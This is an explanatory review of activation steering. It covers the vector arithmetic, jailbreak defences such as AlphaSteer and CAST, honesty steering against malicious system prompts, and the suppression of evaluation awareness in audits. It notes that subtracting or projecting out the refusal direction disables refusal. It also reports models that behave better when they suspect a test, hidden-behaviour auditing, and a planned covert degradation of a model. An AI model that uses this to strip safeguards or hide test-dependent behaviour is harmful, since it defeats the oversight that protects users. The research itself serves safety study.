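# Activation steering and representation engineering: controlling language models and removing their safeguards

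## What activation steering is and how it works

Activation steering changes a language model's behaviour by editing the numbers it computes as it runs, without retraining it or rewriting the prompt. Researchers look for a direction in those numbers that is associated with a behaviour, such as flattering the user or writing formally. They then shift the numbers along that direction to get more of the behaviour, or the opposite way to get less. The wider programme of reading and editing concepts inside a model is called representation engineering.

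Researchers can add a vector to a model's activations to strengthen a behavior or subtract the same vector to weaken it, so a method for making a model behave better is also a method for making it behave worse. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) gives a harmless example in which a user proposes eating only dessert at every meal. When the researchers added a vector for sycophancy (telling users what they want to hear) to the activations of Meta's chat model Llama 2, it called this a great idea. When they subtracted the vector instead, the model declined to recommend the diet and mentioned sugar and fat.

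The same paper warned that people could use the technique to make models more harmful, biased or toxic. Such warnings are now routine. Raj (2026) calls steering "inherently dual use" in *How Far Can You Steer?*, and the ethics statement of *Steering by Influence* (2026) uses nearly the same words.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It first turns each token into a vector, which is a list of numbers. The space of these starting vectors is called the embedding space. The vectors then pass through a stack of layers. In a transformer, the design behind nearly all current language models, each layer uses attention to bring in information from other tokens and a small feed-forward network to transform each token's vector separately.

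Each layer reads the vector it receives, computes something, and adds the result to that vector rather than replacing it. The running vector for each token is called the residual stream, and it can be thought of as the working memory of the computation. After the last layer, the model converts the final vector into a probability for every possible next token, picks one, appends it to the text, and repeats the process.

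An activation is the list of numbers that a model computes at one layer for one token. The four models that Raj tested, all with 7 or 8 billion parameters, have 28 or 32 layers and activations of 3,584 or 4,096 numbers. A model with 32 layers and 4,096 numbers per activation produces about 131,000 residual-stream numbers for each token. The weights are the parameters that a model learns in training, and they stay the same whatever the user types, while the activations are computed anew for every token. Anyone can download the weights of an open-weight model, run it, and inspect or change both its weights and its activations.

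Chat models also go through refusal training, which teaches them to reject unsafe requests. Li, Fastowski and colleagues (2026), in *Analysing the Safety Pitfalls of Steering Vectors*, summarise earlier research as showing that this training suppresses unsafe capabilities without erasing them. Jailbreaks, the methods that make a model comply with requests its developers trained it to refuse, exploit the capabilities that remain. If those capabilities are still in the weights and only a learned tendency to refuse blocks them, then that tendency must appear somewhere in the activations, where someone can edit it through steering.

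### Concepts as directions

Steering relies on an assumption called the linear representation hypothesis. It holds that a model represents a concept as a direction in the space of activations, and that the further an activation extends along that direction, the more of the concept is present. A direction is a list of numbers, the same length as the activation. How far the activation extends along the direction is measured by their dot product, which is calculated by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the results.

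The idea predates chat models. Researchers had already found that arithmetic on word vectors could solve some analogies, and that moving an image generator's internal state in a particular direction could add a smile to a face. For language models, much of the evidence comes from probes, small classifiers that detect a property such as truthfulness or harmful intent from activations. Many probes do this well even though they can only draw a straight boundary, which suggests that the property lies along a line.

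A successful reading doesn't prove that the model uses what the probe reads. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) explains that reading a concept from activations shows only a correlation. To show a cause, an experimenter has to strengthen or suppress the activity and watch the behaviour change. To show that the activity is necessary, the experimenter removes it and measures what the model can no longer do; to show that it is sufficient, the experimenter puts it back after removing it. Steering can therefore be used to test what causes a model's behaviour as well as to control it. *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (Turner, Thiergart and colleagues, 2023) claims its results as evidence that directions cause behaviour, "at least in the limited set of contexts examined".

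There are exceptions, such as the days of the week, which form a circle in activation space according to work cited in *Taxonomy, Opportunities, and Challenges of Representation Engineering for Large Language Models* (Wehner, Abdelnabi and colleagues, 2025), a survey of more than 130 papers. The survey also cites the criticism I would take most seriously, which is that well-chosen edits at random places in a model can also work very well. A successful edit therefore does not show that the concept is represented where the experimenter edited.

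It is unsettled whether a single direction is enough to control refusal. Some researchers found that one vector controls it, others found several independent directions, and *On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) treats the question as open. Steering can work without the full hypothesis, though, as long as a push along the direction changes the output predictably, which an experimenter can test directly.

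### Making a steering vector

The most widely used recipe, according to *White-Box Sensitivity Auditing with Steering Vectors* (2026), is the difference in means. The experimenter collects examples that show the behaviour and examples that show its opposite, runs the model on all of them, and records the activations at one layer. The steering vector is the average of the first group minus the average of the second:

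v = mean(h+) − mean(h−)

Here h+ stands for the activations on examples with the behaviour and h− for those without it.

Consider a toy model whose activations have three numbers, and two pairs of sentences that differ in formality. In the pair about a late train, the formal version gives the activation (5, 1, 4) and the casual version gives (1, 1, 1). In the pair about a dinner invitation, the formal version gives (3, 3, 6) and the casual version gives (1, 3, 1). The formal average is (4, 2, 5) and the casual average is (1, 2, 1), so their difference is v = (3, 0, 4). The middle number of v is zero because it depends only on the topic in this toy model, and the two sentences in each pair share a topic.

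Researchers use matched pairs because of this cancelling. Panickssery and colleagues matched their pairs very closely, using multiple-choice questions that were identical except for the answer letter at the end. One letter stood for the behaviour and the other for its opposite. They used hundreds of pairs because the quirks of any single pair would otherwise end up in the vector.

Raj tested whether any vector of the same size would have the same effect. The three kinds of control included random vectors of equal length and vectors made from the same examples after randomly swapping which answer counted as positive. Across 109 settings, the real vectors shifted the probability of the targeted answer by about 12 percentage points on average, while the shifts from all the controls stayed near zero. The effect therefore depends on the content of the contrast, though Raj also notes that this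 does not show the vector is the model's one true representation of the behaviour.

Other recipes start from similar recordings:

- **Principal components.** Zou and colleagues take the differences between paired activations and compute the line along which they vary most. The drawback, which Wehner and colleagues report from later work, is that the line of greatest variation need not be the line that separates the two groups.
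- **Probe weights.** A linear probe learns one weight for each number in the activation, and this list of weights is already a direction. It gives no indication of how far to push.
- **Sparse autoencoder features.** A sparse autoencoder is a second network that learns to rebuild activations from a few active parts at a time. Each part has its own direction, and many of these turn out to be interpretable. The training does not aim at any particular concept, so a researcher who wants honesty may search the results and not find it.

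*Creating Steering Vectors via Input Optimisation* (2026) uses the difference in means rather than sparse autoencoders, which it says are harder to evaluate and have shown no clear advantage in comparable settings.

### Two edits, worked by hand

With a vector in hand, the simplest edit is to add it:

h' = h + a·v

Here h is the activation, h' is the edited activation, and a is a number that sets the strength of the edit. Positive values of a increase the behaviour, and negative values reduce it.

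The other basic edit removes whatever part of the activation lies along the direction. It uses u, which is v shrunk to length 1:

h' = h − (h·u)u

The dot product h·u measures how much of the concept is present in h. Multiplying it by u gives the part of h that lies along the concept's direction, and subtracting that part from h leaves the rest unchanged. Researchers call this projecting out the direction, or directional ablation.

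In the toy model, v = (3, 0, 4) has length 5, so u = (0.6, 0, 0.8). The formality reading averages 6.4 for the formal sentences and 1.4 for the casual ones. A new sentence with the activation (2, 7, 1) has a reading of 0.6 × 2 + 0.8 × 1 = 2, which is fairly casual.

| Edit | Activation afterwards | Formality reading |
|---|---|---|
| None | (2, 7, 1) | 2 |
| Add half of v (a = 0.5) | (3.5, 7, 3) | 4.5 |
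| Add v (a = 1) | (5, 7, 5) | 7 |
| Subtract v (a = −1) | (−1, 7, −3) | −3 |
| Project out | (0.8, 7, −0.6) | 0 |

Addition moves every activation by the same amount, regardless of how much of the behaviour is already there. *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function* (2024) lists this as a major limitation of plain addition. In the toy model, a sentence that already read 6 would go to 11, well past anything in the examples. Projection instead sets every activation's reading to zero, so it cannot turn a concept up. Zero also need not mean "casual". The casual sentences in the toy model read 1.4, so projecting out formality gives the new sentence a reading that none of the examples had.

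The arithmetic is the same for any concept. *LangFIR* (2026) targets the language a model writes in. Another target is the refusal direction, along which activations differ between requests a model refuses and requests it answers. *Abstention Direction in Large Language Models* (2026) summarises the earlier finding that adding this direction makes a model refuse harmless queries, and subtracting it or projecting it out suppresses refusal of harmful ones.

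### What else moves

In the toy example, the topic number stayed at 7 because v had a zero in that position. Real directions overlap. Suppose politeness lies along (0, 0.6, 0.8), so that it and formality both use the last number. Adding v then raises the sentence's politeness reading from 5 to 8.2, even though the edit was not meant to change politeness.

Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) build a theory of this effect in *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*. They define collateral damage as the average squared change along all the directions that steering was not meant to alter. On one 14-billion-parameter model, accuracy across six benchmarks fell as collateral damage rose, with a correlation stronger than −0.9. On another model, plain addition strong enough to succeed 30–40% of the time reduced performance on other tasks by 10–20%.

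Part of the trouble may be that adding v changes the activation's length. In the toy example, the activation becomes about a third longer, so later layers receive a vector of unusual length. Some methods therefore rotate the activation towards the target direction and keep its length fixed. In the same comparison, one such method preserved performance but succeeded less than 10% of the time. Nguyen and colleagues propose a version that also keeps the length fixed but chooses a path that disturbs commonly used directions as little as possible.

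Raj studied how strongly a model can be steered before it gets worse at other things. The study covered four models and seven behaviours, steering both toward and away from each behaviour, for 56 combinations in all. For each combination, Raj looked for the strongest useful steering that kept losses on three general-ability benchmarks within a set limit, then retested that setting on fresh data.

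| Permitted loss (percentage points) | Combinations with any usable push | Held up on fresh data |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 24 of 56 | 9 |
| 3 | 55 of 56 | 40 |
| 5 | 56 of 56 | 43 |

The low count in the top row may partly reflect cautious statistics, according to the paper. Even so, passing these benchmarks did not guarantee accuracy on other tasks. At the 3-point setting, accuracy fell by about 10 points on average on a set of school mathematics problems that the selection had not protected. That test was small, and only 14 of the 56 individual drops were statistically clear.

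The study also found that adding and subtracting a behaviour's vector often do not have opposite effects. In free-form answers, sycophancy changed as the formula predicts, scoring 1.35 on a scale from 0 to 4 with the vector subtracted, 2.29 with no edit and 2.77 with the vector added. But hallucination, the invention of facts, rose from 1.86 to about 2.08 whether its vector was added or subtracted. Refusal fell when its vector was subtracted but did not rise when it was added.

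### Steering, prompting and fine-tuning

Most people who want a model to behave differently write a prompt. Developers can also fine-tune, which means training the model further on new examples. The three methods act on different things:

| Method | What it changes | Access it needs | How to undo it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompting | The input text | The ability to send text | Delete the prompt |
| Fine-tuning | The weights | The weights, or a training service the developer offers | Return to a saved copy of the old weights |
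| Activation steering | The activations, while the model runs | The model's internals | Switch the edit off (a = 0) |

The main practical limit on steering is access to the model's activations. Turner and colleagues point out that the method requires this access and that commercial interfaces generally do not provide it. Steering is therefore usually possible only for a model's developer or for someone running an open-weight model.

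The last column needs a qualification because, as Wehner and colleagues note, adding a fixed vector to a layer's output can be equivalent to changing a constant already stored in the weights. Someone with the weights can therefore make a steering edit permanent and share the altered model as an ordinary file.

Steering has some advantages over prompting and fine-tuning. Its strength can be adjusted continuously, whereas a word is either in a prompt or not, and it takes up no room in the prompt. It needs only forward passes (ordinary runs of the model), while fine-tuning also needs backward passes, which use more compute to work out how to adjust each weight. According to *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026), steering also usually needs less data than fine-tuning. However, Turner and colleagues doubt that steering can teach a model a new skill, which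 fine-tuning can do.

Wehner and colleagues tallied the published comparisons and found that representation engineering outperformed prompting in roughly three quarters of them and fine-tuning in about seven in ten. They add that most of these comparisons come from papers proposing a steering method, which biases the result in favour of steering. On AxBench, a dedicated benchmark they discuss, prompting was better at steering towards concrete topics.

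Whether steering works better than prompting seems to depend on the target behaviour. *What Can We Actually Steer?* (2025) compared the two on several kinds of behaviour. For personality traits, steering scored 90.8 and prompting 87.9. For imitating public figures, steering scored 51.4 and prompting 89.1. According to the paper, this is because steering can strengthen a disposition the model already has but struggles to supply knowledge that is not active in the context. That fits the doubt about whether steering can add new skills.

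Steering vectors can also be combined with system prompts. Panickssery and colleagues measured corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction or change, in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. The average probability of the corrigible answer was 0.57 with no intervention, 0.79 with a system prompt asking for it, 0.83 with the vector alone and 0.93 with both. However, adding the sycophancy vector to that model slightly lowered its multiple-choice sycophancy score, from 0.63 to 0.60, when it was meant to raise it. For three of the seven behaviours, the vector could shift the model further in both directions than fine-tuning could, though they had not tuned the training settings and say that better ones might shrink the gap.

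### Where the methods came from

Researchers were editing activations to control text before the current terms came into use. In 2020 Sumanth Dathathri and colleagues used a separate classifier to shift a model's activations towards a chosen attribute, and in 2022 Nishant Subramani and colleagues extracted vectors that could make a frozen model produce particular sentences. Subramani's method required a separate optimisation for each vector.

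In August 2023 Turner and colleagues showed that a steering vector could be found by subtraction instead of optimisation. Their method, activation addition, takes just one pair of prompts, such as "Love" and "Hate", and subtracts the activations for the second from those for the first. With this vector added, GPT-2-XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from OpenAI, continued an opening about hating someone with a declaration of love. At the best setting, a vector for weddings raised the share of completions containing wedding-related words from about 2% to more than 90%. The researchers were surprised that activations from separate runs could be combined this way, since the model had not been trained for it. Kenneth Li and colleagues had independently developed a similar technique for truthfulness that acts on selected attention components.

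Zou and colleagues named the wider programme "representation engineering" that October. They contrasted it with mechanistic interpretability, which tries to explain a network from the bottom up through its neurons and the circuits they form. Representation engineering works from the top down, starting with patterns across many neurons. They divided it into reading a concept and controlling it, and their control operations already included adding a vector and projecting one out.

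In December, Panickssery and colleagues introduced contrastive activation addition, which uses many pairs of prompts instead of one. They also moved from models that only continue text to chat models with safety training, and from topics like weddings to behaviours that worry safety researchers, such as sycophancy, refusal and resistance to being shut down.

By 2025, Wehner and colleagues could count over 100 new papers in the field within a year. They sort the methods for finding a concept in a model into three groups. The first reads activations on chosen inputs, as the difference in means does. The second optimises a vector until the model's outputs score well. The third, which includes sparse autoencoders, learns many features first and labels them afterwards. The ways of editing the model have also multiplied. Some use matrices instead of single vectors, some steer only on inputs that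 seem to need it, and some change the weights.

The survey lists 83 successful experiments and 2 failures for the seven concepts that researchers have steered most often, including truthfulness and privacy. It advises reading that record critically because failed experiments are less likely to be published. It adds that more neutral investigations often find concepts that are hard to steer, and that even a vector that works on average can push the model the wrong way on particular inputs.

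## Steering used to make models safer

One of the earliest safety uses of steering was to make models answer truthfully. In 2023 Kenneth Li and colleagues introduced inference-time intervention, based on the idea that a model's activations can carry information about what is true even when its answer is wrong. The method trains probes on the model's attention components, picks the components that best separate true statements from false ones, and shifts only those towards truth as the model writes. In *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence*, Herbster, Zborowski and colleagues (2026) credit the method with establishing the pattern of using probes to choose where to edit.

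Researchers have since steered models to refuse disguised harmful requests and to stay honest when told to lie. Developers also use steering to check whether a model behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. In most of this work, the hard part is changing the model's behaviour only where needed.

### The cost of refusing everything

The most direct defence against jailbreaks is to add the refusal direction to the model's activations on every request. *AlphaSteer* (Sheng, Shen and colleagues, 2025) tested this on three open-weight models of 7 to 9 billion parameters. The researchers took 100 harmful questions, disguised them with seven published jailbreak methods, and had OpenAI's GPT-4o judge whether each attack had failed. Llama-3.1-8B resisted 48% of the attacks without the added direction and 100% with it.

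The vector also made both models much less useful. Llama had answered 92.4% of the questions in XSTest, a set of safe questions that an overcautious model might mistake for dangerous ones, but with the vector it answered only 4%. Alibaba's Qwen2.5-7B still answered 72% of them, but its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, dropped from 96% to 1%.

Adding a fixed steering vector shifts the model's activations by the same amount on every request, so a vector large enough to make the model refuse a well-disguised attack will often make it refuse a harmless question about gift wrapping too.

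Some researchers have tried to reduce false refusals by refining the vector. A method named Surgical subtracts the part of the refusal direction associated with these refusals, but still adds the rest to every request. With Surgical, Llama answered only 62% of the XSTest questions.

### Steering only when a request looks harmful

Conditional steering checks a request before deciding whether to change the model's activations. In CAST, a version that Bruce Lee and colleagues proposed in 2024, the system compares the activations for a request with a pattern typical of harmful requests. If the similarity passes a threshold, the system adds the refusal vector; otherwise it leaves the activations unchanged.

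Much then depends on the check. In the tests by Sheng and colleagues, Llama with CAST answered 90% of the XSTest questions, close to its normal rate. But all three models scored zero on both sets of mathematics problems with CAST, because it misclassified the problems as malicious requests and the models refused them. *Detecting What Queries Seek* (Luo, Wei and Zhao, 2026) reports a similar error. A model running CAST refused to say how many grams of crisps would fit within a daily calorie target, on the grounds that food could cause harm.

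AlphaSteer replaces the yes-or-no check with a calculation. Instead of adding a fixed vector, it computes a new one from each activation:

h' = h + λΔh

Here λ sets the strength and Δ is a matrix, a grid of numbers that turns one vector into another. Sheng and colleagues want Δh to be close to zero for harmless requests and close to the refusal vector r for harmful ones.

To meet the first requirement, they collect activations from many harmless requests and look for directions along which none of those activations extends. Mathematicians call the set of such directions the null space. The researchers then build a matrix P that keeps only the part of an activation lying in the null space and discards the rest. They write Δ as the product of P and a second matrix, Δ̃, so that

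Δh = Δ̃(Ph)

For a harmless request, Ph is zero, so multiplying it by Δ̃ also gives zero, whatever values Δ̃ contains. The researchers can therefore choose these values to meet the second requirement. They use a form of linear regression to fit Δ̃ so that it maps Ph to r for harmful requests.

Suppose again that activations have three numbers, and that the harmless ones look like (2, 1, 0) and (1, 3, 0). Their third number is always zero, so P keeps the third number and sets the other two to zero. P turns a harmful request's activation of (2, 1, 4) into (0, 0, 4), which Δ̃ turns into r. P turns a new harmless request's activation of (5, 2, 0) into (0, 0, 0), so the model runs as usual. A request at (2, 1, 1) gets a quarter of r, because the edit is proportional to the part of the activation that P keeps.

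In practice, harmless text uses nearly every direction at least slightly. Sheng and colleagues therefore treat the least-used directions as if they were empty, so steering still changes harmless activations very slightly. The constraint is also based on a sample of harmless requests, so a harmless request quite unlike those could still set off some steering, though the XSTest result is reassuring on that point.

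| Defence on Llama-3.1-8B | Jailbreaks resisted | Safe questions answered | School maths correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 48% | 92.4% | 81% |
| Refusal vector on every request | 100% | 4% | 65% |
| Conditional steering (CAST) | 80.6% | 90% | 0% |
| AlphaSteer | 91.9% | 91.2% | 84% |

The gains were larger on the other two models, which started out weaker. Qwen2.5-7B went from resisting 21% of attacks to 97%, and Google's Gemma-2-9B from 25% to 98%. The weakest result was on Llama with requests written in cipher, where AlphaSteer raised resistance from 0% to 63%. All seven attacks predate AlphaSteer, so the test does not cover attackers who design prompts to get around it.

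In a paper at the ACL conference in July 2026, Luo and colleagues kept the yes-or-no check but looked for a better signal for it. CAST uses the residual stream, which mixes information from every earlier layer and from other tokens. Luo and colleagues instead use the output of a single layer's feed-forward network before it joins the stream.

They chose it because researchers often interpret feed-forward networks as a kind of memory. On this view, one half of the network matches the input against stored patterns, and the other half supplies the content that goes with each match. A harmful request rewritten as a story or a coding exercise still requires the same knowledge, so it should set off many of the same matches. In a plot of the two kinds of activation, the feed-forward outputs formed tighter and better-separated groups of harmful and harmless requests.

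The method averages the feed-forward outputs over all the tokens in a request and compresses the result to a few dimensions. It then compares this summary with the averages for harmful and harmless requests. If the summary is more similar to the harmful average by a large enough margin, the method adds the refusal vector.

With the defence, three models of roughly 4 to 8 billion parameters resisted 97–98% of attacks on average across five jailbreak methods. Without it, Microsoft's Phi4-mini resisted 66%, and Gemma3-4B and Qwen3-8B resisted 44% each. The models' average score on four tests of ordinary usefulness fell by about two percentage points. Increasing the steering strength on Qwen3-8B caused almost no further loss on harmless tasks, because harmless requests rarely triggered the steering.

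Luo and colleagues also tested CAST and got very different results from Sheng and colleagues. CAST resisted 92–99% of attacks and did slightly better than their own method on Gemma. It barely changed mathematics accuracy on Phi4-mini and lowered it by about four points on Qwen3-8B, but on Gemma it cut accuracy from 85% to 25%. Conditional steering therefore doesn't always produce the zeros in the table above, which probably reflect the particular models and thresholds. Because each team set up its rivals' methods itself, the rankings are less reliable than the broad finding that selective steering can stop most known attacks with a modest loss of performance.

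Anthropic planned to use something similar in a commercial product, though not against jailbreaks. According to Forethought's *Notes on Inference Integrity*, the June 2026 system card for Claude Fable 5 described a classifier that would detect when someone was using the model to develop frontier language models. Anthropic would then silently make the model less helpful, possibly with steering vectors. Users can see a refusal and go elsewhere, but they cannot easily notice a steering vector. Forethought objected that hidden degradation plausibly broke Anthropic's published commitment that Claude will either help as well as it can or make clear where it is not doing so. After strong criticism, Anthropic replaced the plan within 48 hours with a visible switch to an older model, as *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 the system card* recounts.

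### Keeping a model honest under a malicious system prompt

Refusal is only one kind of safe behaviour. A business that builds on a chat model usually writes a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that the model reads before the user's message. If the system prompt tells the model to deceive users, a filter on the users' messages won't detect this, because those messages will look harmless.

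Herbster and colleagues studied this case in April 2026 with two models, Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen3.6-27B. In each scenario, the model plays an agent that has made a specific mistake, such as missing a security hole in a code review, and the affected user asks about it. The honest and malicious system prompts differ only in their closing instruction, which is either to report truthfully or to deflect. The researchers made their honesty direction from 50 such scenarios and tested it on 112 others.

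They compared plain addition with two methods that edit only the tokens that need it. Both take each token's reading along the honesty direction, and both leave the token alone if that reading is above a boundary m:

- **Steering to a target** moves every reading below the boundary to the same value, typical of honest answers.
- **Steering to the mirror image** reflects the reading across the boundary, so that a reading of ρ becomes 2m − ρ.

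The formality example from the previous section shows the difference. The formal sentences there averaged 6.4 and the casual ones 1.4, so a natural boundary is the midpoint, 3.9. The target method moves a sentence with a reading of 2 to 6.4, and the mirror method moves it to 5.8. For a borderline sentence with a reading of 3.8, the target method still moves it to 6.4, but the mirror method moves it only to 4.0. Unlike plain addition, neither method changes a sentence that already has a reading of 6.

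A separate language model scored each answer from 0 to 100 for honesty and for coherence, meaning fluent, grammatical and well-organised text. These are the results for Llama:

| System prompt and steering | Honesty | Coherence |
|---|---|---|
| Honest prompt, no steering | 93 | 95 |
| Malicious prompt, no steering | 24 | 94 |
| Malicious prompt, plain addition | 75 | 89 |
| Malicious prompt, target method | 77 | 87 |
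| Malicious prompt, mirror method | 62 | 89 |

On the judge's scale, 24 means actively suppressing the truth, 62 means partial disclosure, and 77 means good disclosure with minor hedging. Steering therefore recovered much but not all of the lost honesty. When the researchers edited only the generated tokens and not the prompt tokens, honesty reached just 38 to 42.

Honesty steering lowered coherence by about 5 to 7 points compared with the malicious prompt alone, despite the paper's title. The researchers considered only settings that kept at least 90% of the honest model's coherence, which partly guaranteed that the loss would be small. The scores also appear to come from the same search that picked the settings, which would inflate them slightly. In a second set of tests, the malicious prompt told the model to be dismissive of people in distress. Steering raised the compassion score from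 25 to between 71 and 78, compared with 81 under a well-meaning prompt, and the mirror method did not reduce coherence.

The three methods differed more in their side effects. Plain addition reduced performance on all three benchmarks of general ability, while the mirror method preserved it best. The target method did well except when steering Llama towards honesty. Llama's activations for neutral text fell near or below the honesty boundary, so the method kept correcting text that was neither honest nor dishonest. Plain addition also made the model repeat itself the most over conversations of up to ten turns.

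The same honesty direction also worked beyond the kind of prompt first tested. On MASK, a benchmark that pressures models to lie, the target method raised Llama's honesty score from 53.6% to 81.2%. Herbster and colleagues also tested a version of Llama that fine-tuning on risky financial advice had made more dishonest in general. Its score had fallen to 46.2%, and steering raised it to 79.4%, even though the direction came from the original model. A developer could therefore extract a direction once, from a model it trusts, and keep using it after further training.

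In the game *Among Us*, some players are impostors who win by deceiving the rest of the crew. The researchers steered only the impostors towards honesty, and the crew's win rate rose from 49% to 95%. This is strong evidence that the direction controls deception in long interactions between several models. It also shows that the steering is indiscriminate, since it suppresses deception even when the game calls for it, and a user who wanted a good opponent would consider the steered model broken.

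### Persona vectors and steering during training

In the financial example, steering corrected a model after training had damaged it. In 2025 researchers at Anthropic introduced persona vectors, which developers can also use during training to prevent such damage. According to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), a developer describes a character trait in ordinary language, and an automated process produces the activations that go with it. The vector is again a difference in means.

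The developer can then track the trait by measuring how far a model's activations extend along the vector. A rise during fine-tuning would suggest that the model is picking up the trait, perhaps before anyone notices it in the answers. Subtracting the vector from the finished model suppresses the trait but, as usual, risks disturbing other behavior.

Developers can also add the vector for an *unwanted* trait while fine-tuning a model. Suppose the training data contains many flattering answers. Ordinary fine-tuning makes such answers more likely by changing the weights, which it can do in a way that shifts the model's activations towards flattery. If the developer adds the flattery vector throughout training, the activations are already shifted, so training should change the weights less in that direction. When the developer removes the vector afterwards, the model should return to roughly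 its former level of flattery while keeping what else it learned from the data.

The finished model needs no editing while it runs, an advantage over the other methods in this section. But the developer has to know which traits to guard against. A vector for flattery offers no obvious protection against data that also teaches the model to invent facts.

### Suppressing a model's awareness of being tested

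Before releasing a model, developers test its behaviour in staged situations. Models often recognise these situations as tests, an ability known as evaluation awareness. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test would pass and then misbehave after release.

Reading a model's written reasoning helps only if it reflects what drives the model's behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5.1, published in September, rated it among the most capable models the company had tested at controlling what its reasoning contains. Steering allows a check that doesn't rely on the written reasoning. Researchers find the direction in the model's activations that separates tests from real use, suppress it, and rerun the tests to see whether the behaviour gets worse.

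Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 system card* (2025) included experiments of this kind, using staged opportunities to misbehave and longer simulated conversations. The February 2026 card for Claude Opus 4.6 included a wider range, with tests of deception, sycophancy and biological knowledge. The biology tests presumably checked whether the model was hiding what it knew.

*Claude Opus 4.6*, a post by the blogger thezvi, quotes the main result, which is that suppressing evaluation awareness made Opus 4.6 modestly more likely to cooperate with misuse and with harmful system prompts, and had limited effects on the other evaluations. Anthropic offered two possible explanations. The model may be more likely to help with misuse in real use than ordinary tests suggest. Alternatively, noticing that a request looks like a test may be one of the ways the model recognises malicious requests, in which case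 suppressing this removes a safeguard that would also have worked in real use.

The distinction matters because only the first explanation means that the tests give false comfort. As thezvi notes, it shouldn't be very hard to design an experiment that tells the two apart. The method was also limited because steering reduced how often the model mentioned being tested but had much less effect on its unstated awareness. When behaviour does not change under steering, that may be because the model is still aware of being tested.

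Anthropic saw a similar pattern in Claude Mythos Preview, whose card came out in April 2026. According to the summary in *Evaluation Awareness*, the company suppressed directions for test awareness, sensitivity to monitoring and pretending to be aligned. The model again became more cooperative with misuse and harmful system prompts, but its power-seeking and self-preservation changed little.

More recent reporting has less detail on the most important question, how test awareness affects a model's behavior. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, November 2026) points out that in the card for Mythos 5.2, signs of test awareness influencing the model's choices appeared in 43% of audit transcripts, up from 35% for Mythos 5.1. Yet the card gives little or no estimate of whether that awareness makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. Suppressing the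 awareness and repeating the audit would be an obvious way to find out.

Work on open-weight models suggests that such an experiment can succeed, at least on small models. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) reports that steering weakened Llama-3.1-8B's ability to tell tests from real deployment. The steering direction affected three separate tasks, while random vectors of the same size had none of these effects. General accuracy dropped only modestly. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that steering toward greater awareness made models mention being tested more often, though the effect depended heavily on the model. At some settings the steering was too strong, and Qwen3-32B returned empty answers.

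*Quantifying Self-Preservation Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) checks whether models were hiding a bias towards their own survival because they recognised the test. The researchers used steering both to suppress and to increase models' awareness of being tested. Suppressing it did not raise the measured bias in either of the models they report. Increasing it in Llama 3.3 Nemotron 49B lowered the bias score from 56.7% to 39.9%, so that model does seem to behave better when it suspects a test. Before steering, it voiced such a suspicion in under 1% of cases, so there may have been little for the suppression to remove.

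It is also unclear what these directions represent. In *Sycophancy Towards Researchers Drives Performative Misalignment* (2026), researchers steered OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-20b with features related to scheming, in which a model covertly pursues its own goals, and then with features related to sycophancy. Both increased evaluation awareness by a similar amount. Fine-tuning models to be more sycophantic had the same effect. Evaluation awareness may therefore be closely related to sycophancy, and an auditor who changes one may also change the other.

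Steering can also help auditors uncover behaviour that a model has learned to conceal. Researchers trained each model in the AuditBench benchmark to have a hidden habit and to deny it when asked, and an investigating agent tries to discover the habit. The agent succeeded about 80–90% of the time when its tools included the honesty steering of Herbster and colleagues, compared with about 40% on the same models with the benchmark's original honesty-steering tool. The side effects of steering hardly matter in an audit, because customers don't use the steered model.

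### Making training data for safety detectors

Researchers also steer models to misbehave in order to collect examples of bad answers. Companies need many of these examples to train detectors that flag toxic, false or sycophantic answers. Safety training makes such answers rare, and a well-trained model that is asked to produce them may refuse or do it unconvincingly.

Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*, steered a 7-billion-parameter model, OLMo-2, towards four faults: toxicity, sycophancy, hallucination, and unfaithfulness to a source document. They replaced the bad answers in existing training sets with the steered model's answers, trained a detector on each new set, and tested it on real answers. For comparison, they trained other detectors on bad answers obtained by prompting.

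For three of the four faults, the best detector trained on steered data outperformed the one trained on prompted data. But only 41 of the 136 steering configurations produced a better detector than prompting, and none of the 28 for toxicity did. The researchers trained at least 28 detectors on steered data for each fault and only one on prompted data, so the best steered detector had many more chances to score well by luck. Steering won most often for unfaithfulness, where one of the steering methods reached a detection score of about 0.70 at best (0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect).

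Their explanation for the failures is useful beyond this application. Stronger steering made the answers display the fault more clearly, but it also made them less coherent and more alike. A detector trained on many versions of the same bad answer learns to recognise little else. Across the experiments, the more strongly the answers displayed the fault, the worse the resulting detector tended to be. Combining the strength of the fault with a measure of diversity gave a more consistent guide to which settings would work, though the correlations were moderate.

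The team also generated text with a 32-billion-parameter version of the same model and found it harder to steer well. The smaller model did significantly better on success, coherence and diversity combined in 8 of 16 comparisons, and the larger one did in 2. This difference could easily be specific to OLMo, since the team compared only two models from that family. If larger models are harder to steer in general, that would be a problem for steering as a safety tool, because most of the defences described above have been tried only on small models.

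### How reliable is steering?

The best-known objection comes from Daniel Tan and colleagues, who in 2024 examined how steering vectors behave on individual inputs instead of on average. According to a summary by Deshpande and colleagues, they found that many concepts could not be steered at all, and that even for those that could, a substantial share of examples moved in the opposite direction. Most results tables in this field would show a vector as a success if it made a model more honest overall but less honest on one question in ten.

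Evaluations can also make steering look more effective than it is. Herbster and colleagues cite work by Itamar Pres and colleagues showing that the usual single-question tests systematically overestimate its effects. Text quality often goes unchecked. SteeringSafety, a 2025 benchmark covering 17 safety datasets, did not test whether the steered answers were coherent. It did find that steering one behaviour often changes others, which can weaken safeguards.

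Another objection to steering is that simpler methods work better. Prompting outperformed it on AxBench, a benchmark that Zhengxuan Wu and colleagues published in 2025. The same year, Rowan Wang and colleagues at Anthropic tested ways to make dishonest models tell the truth and reported that steering helped only weakly and fine-tuning helped more.

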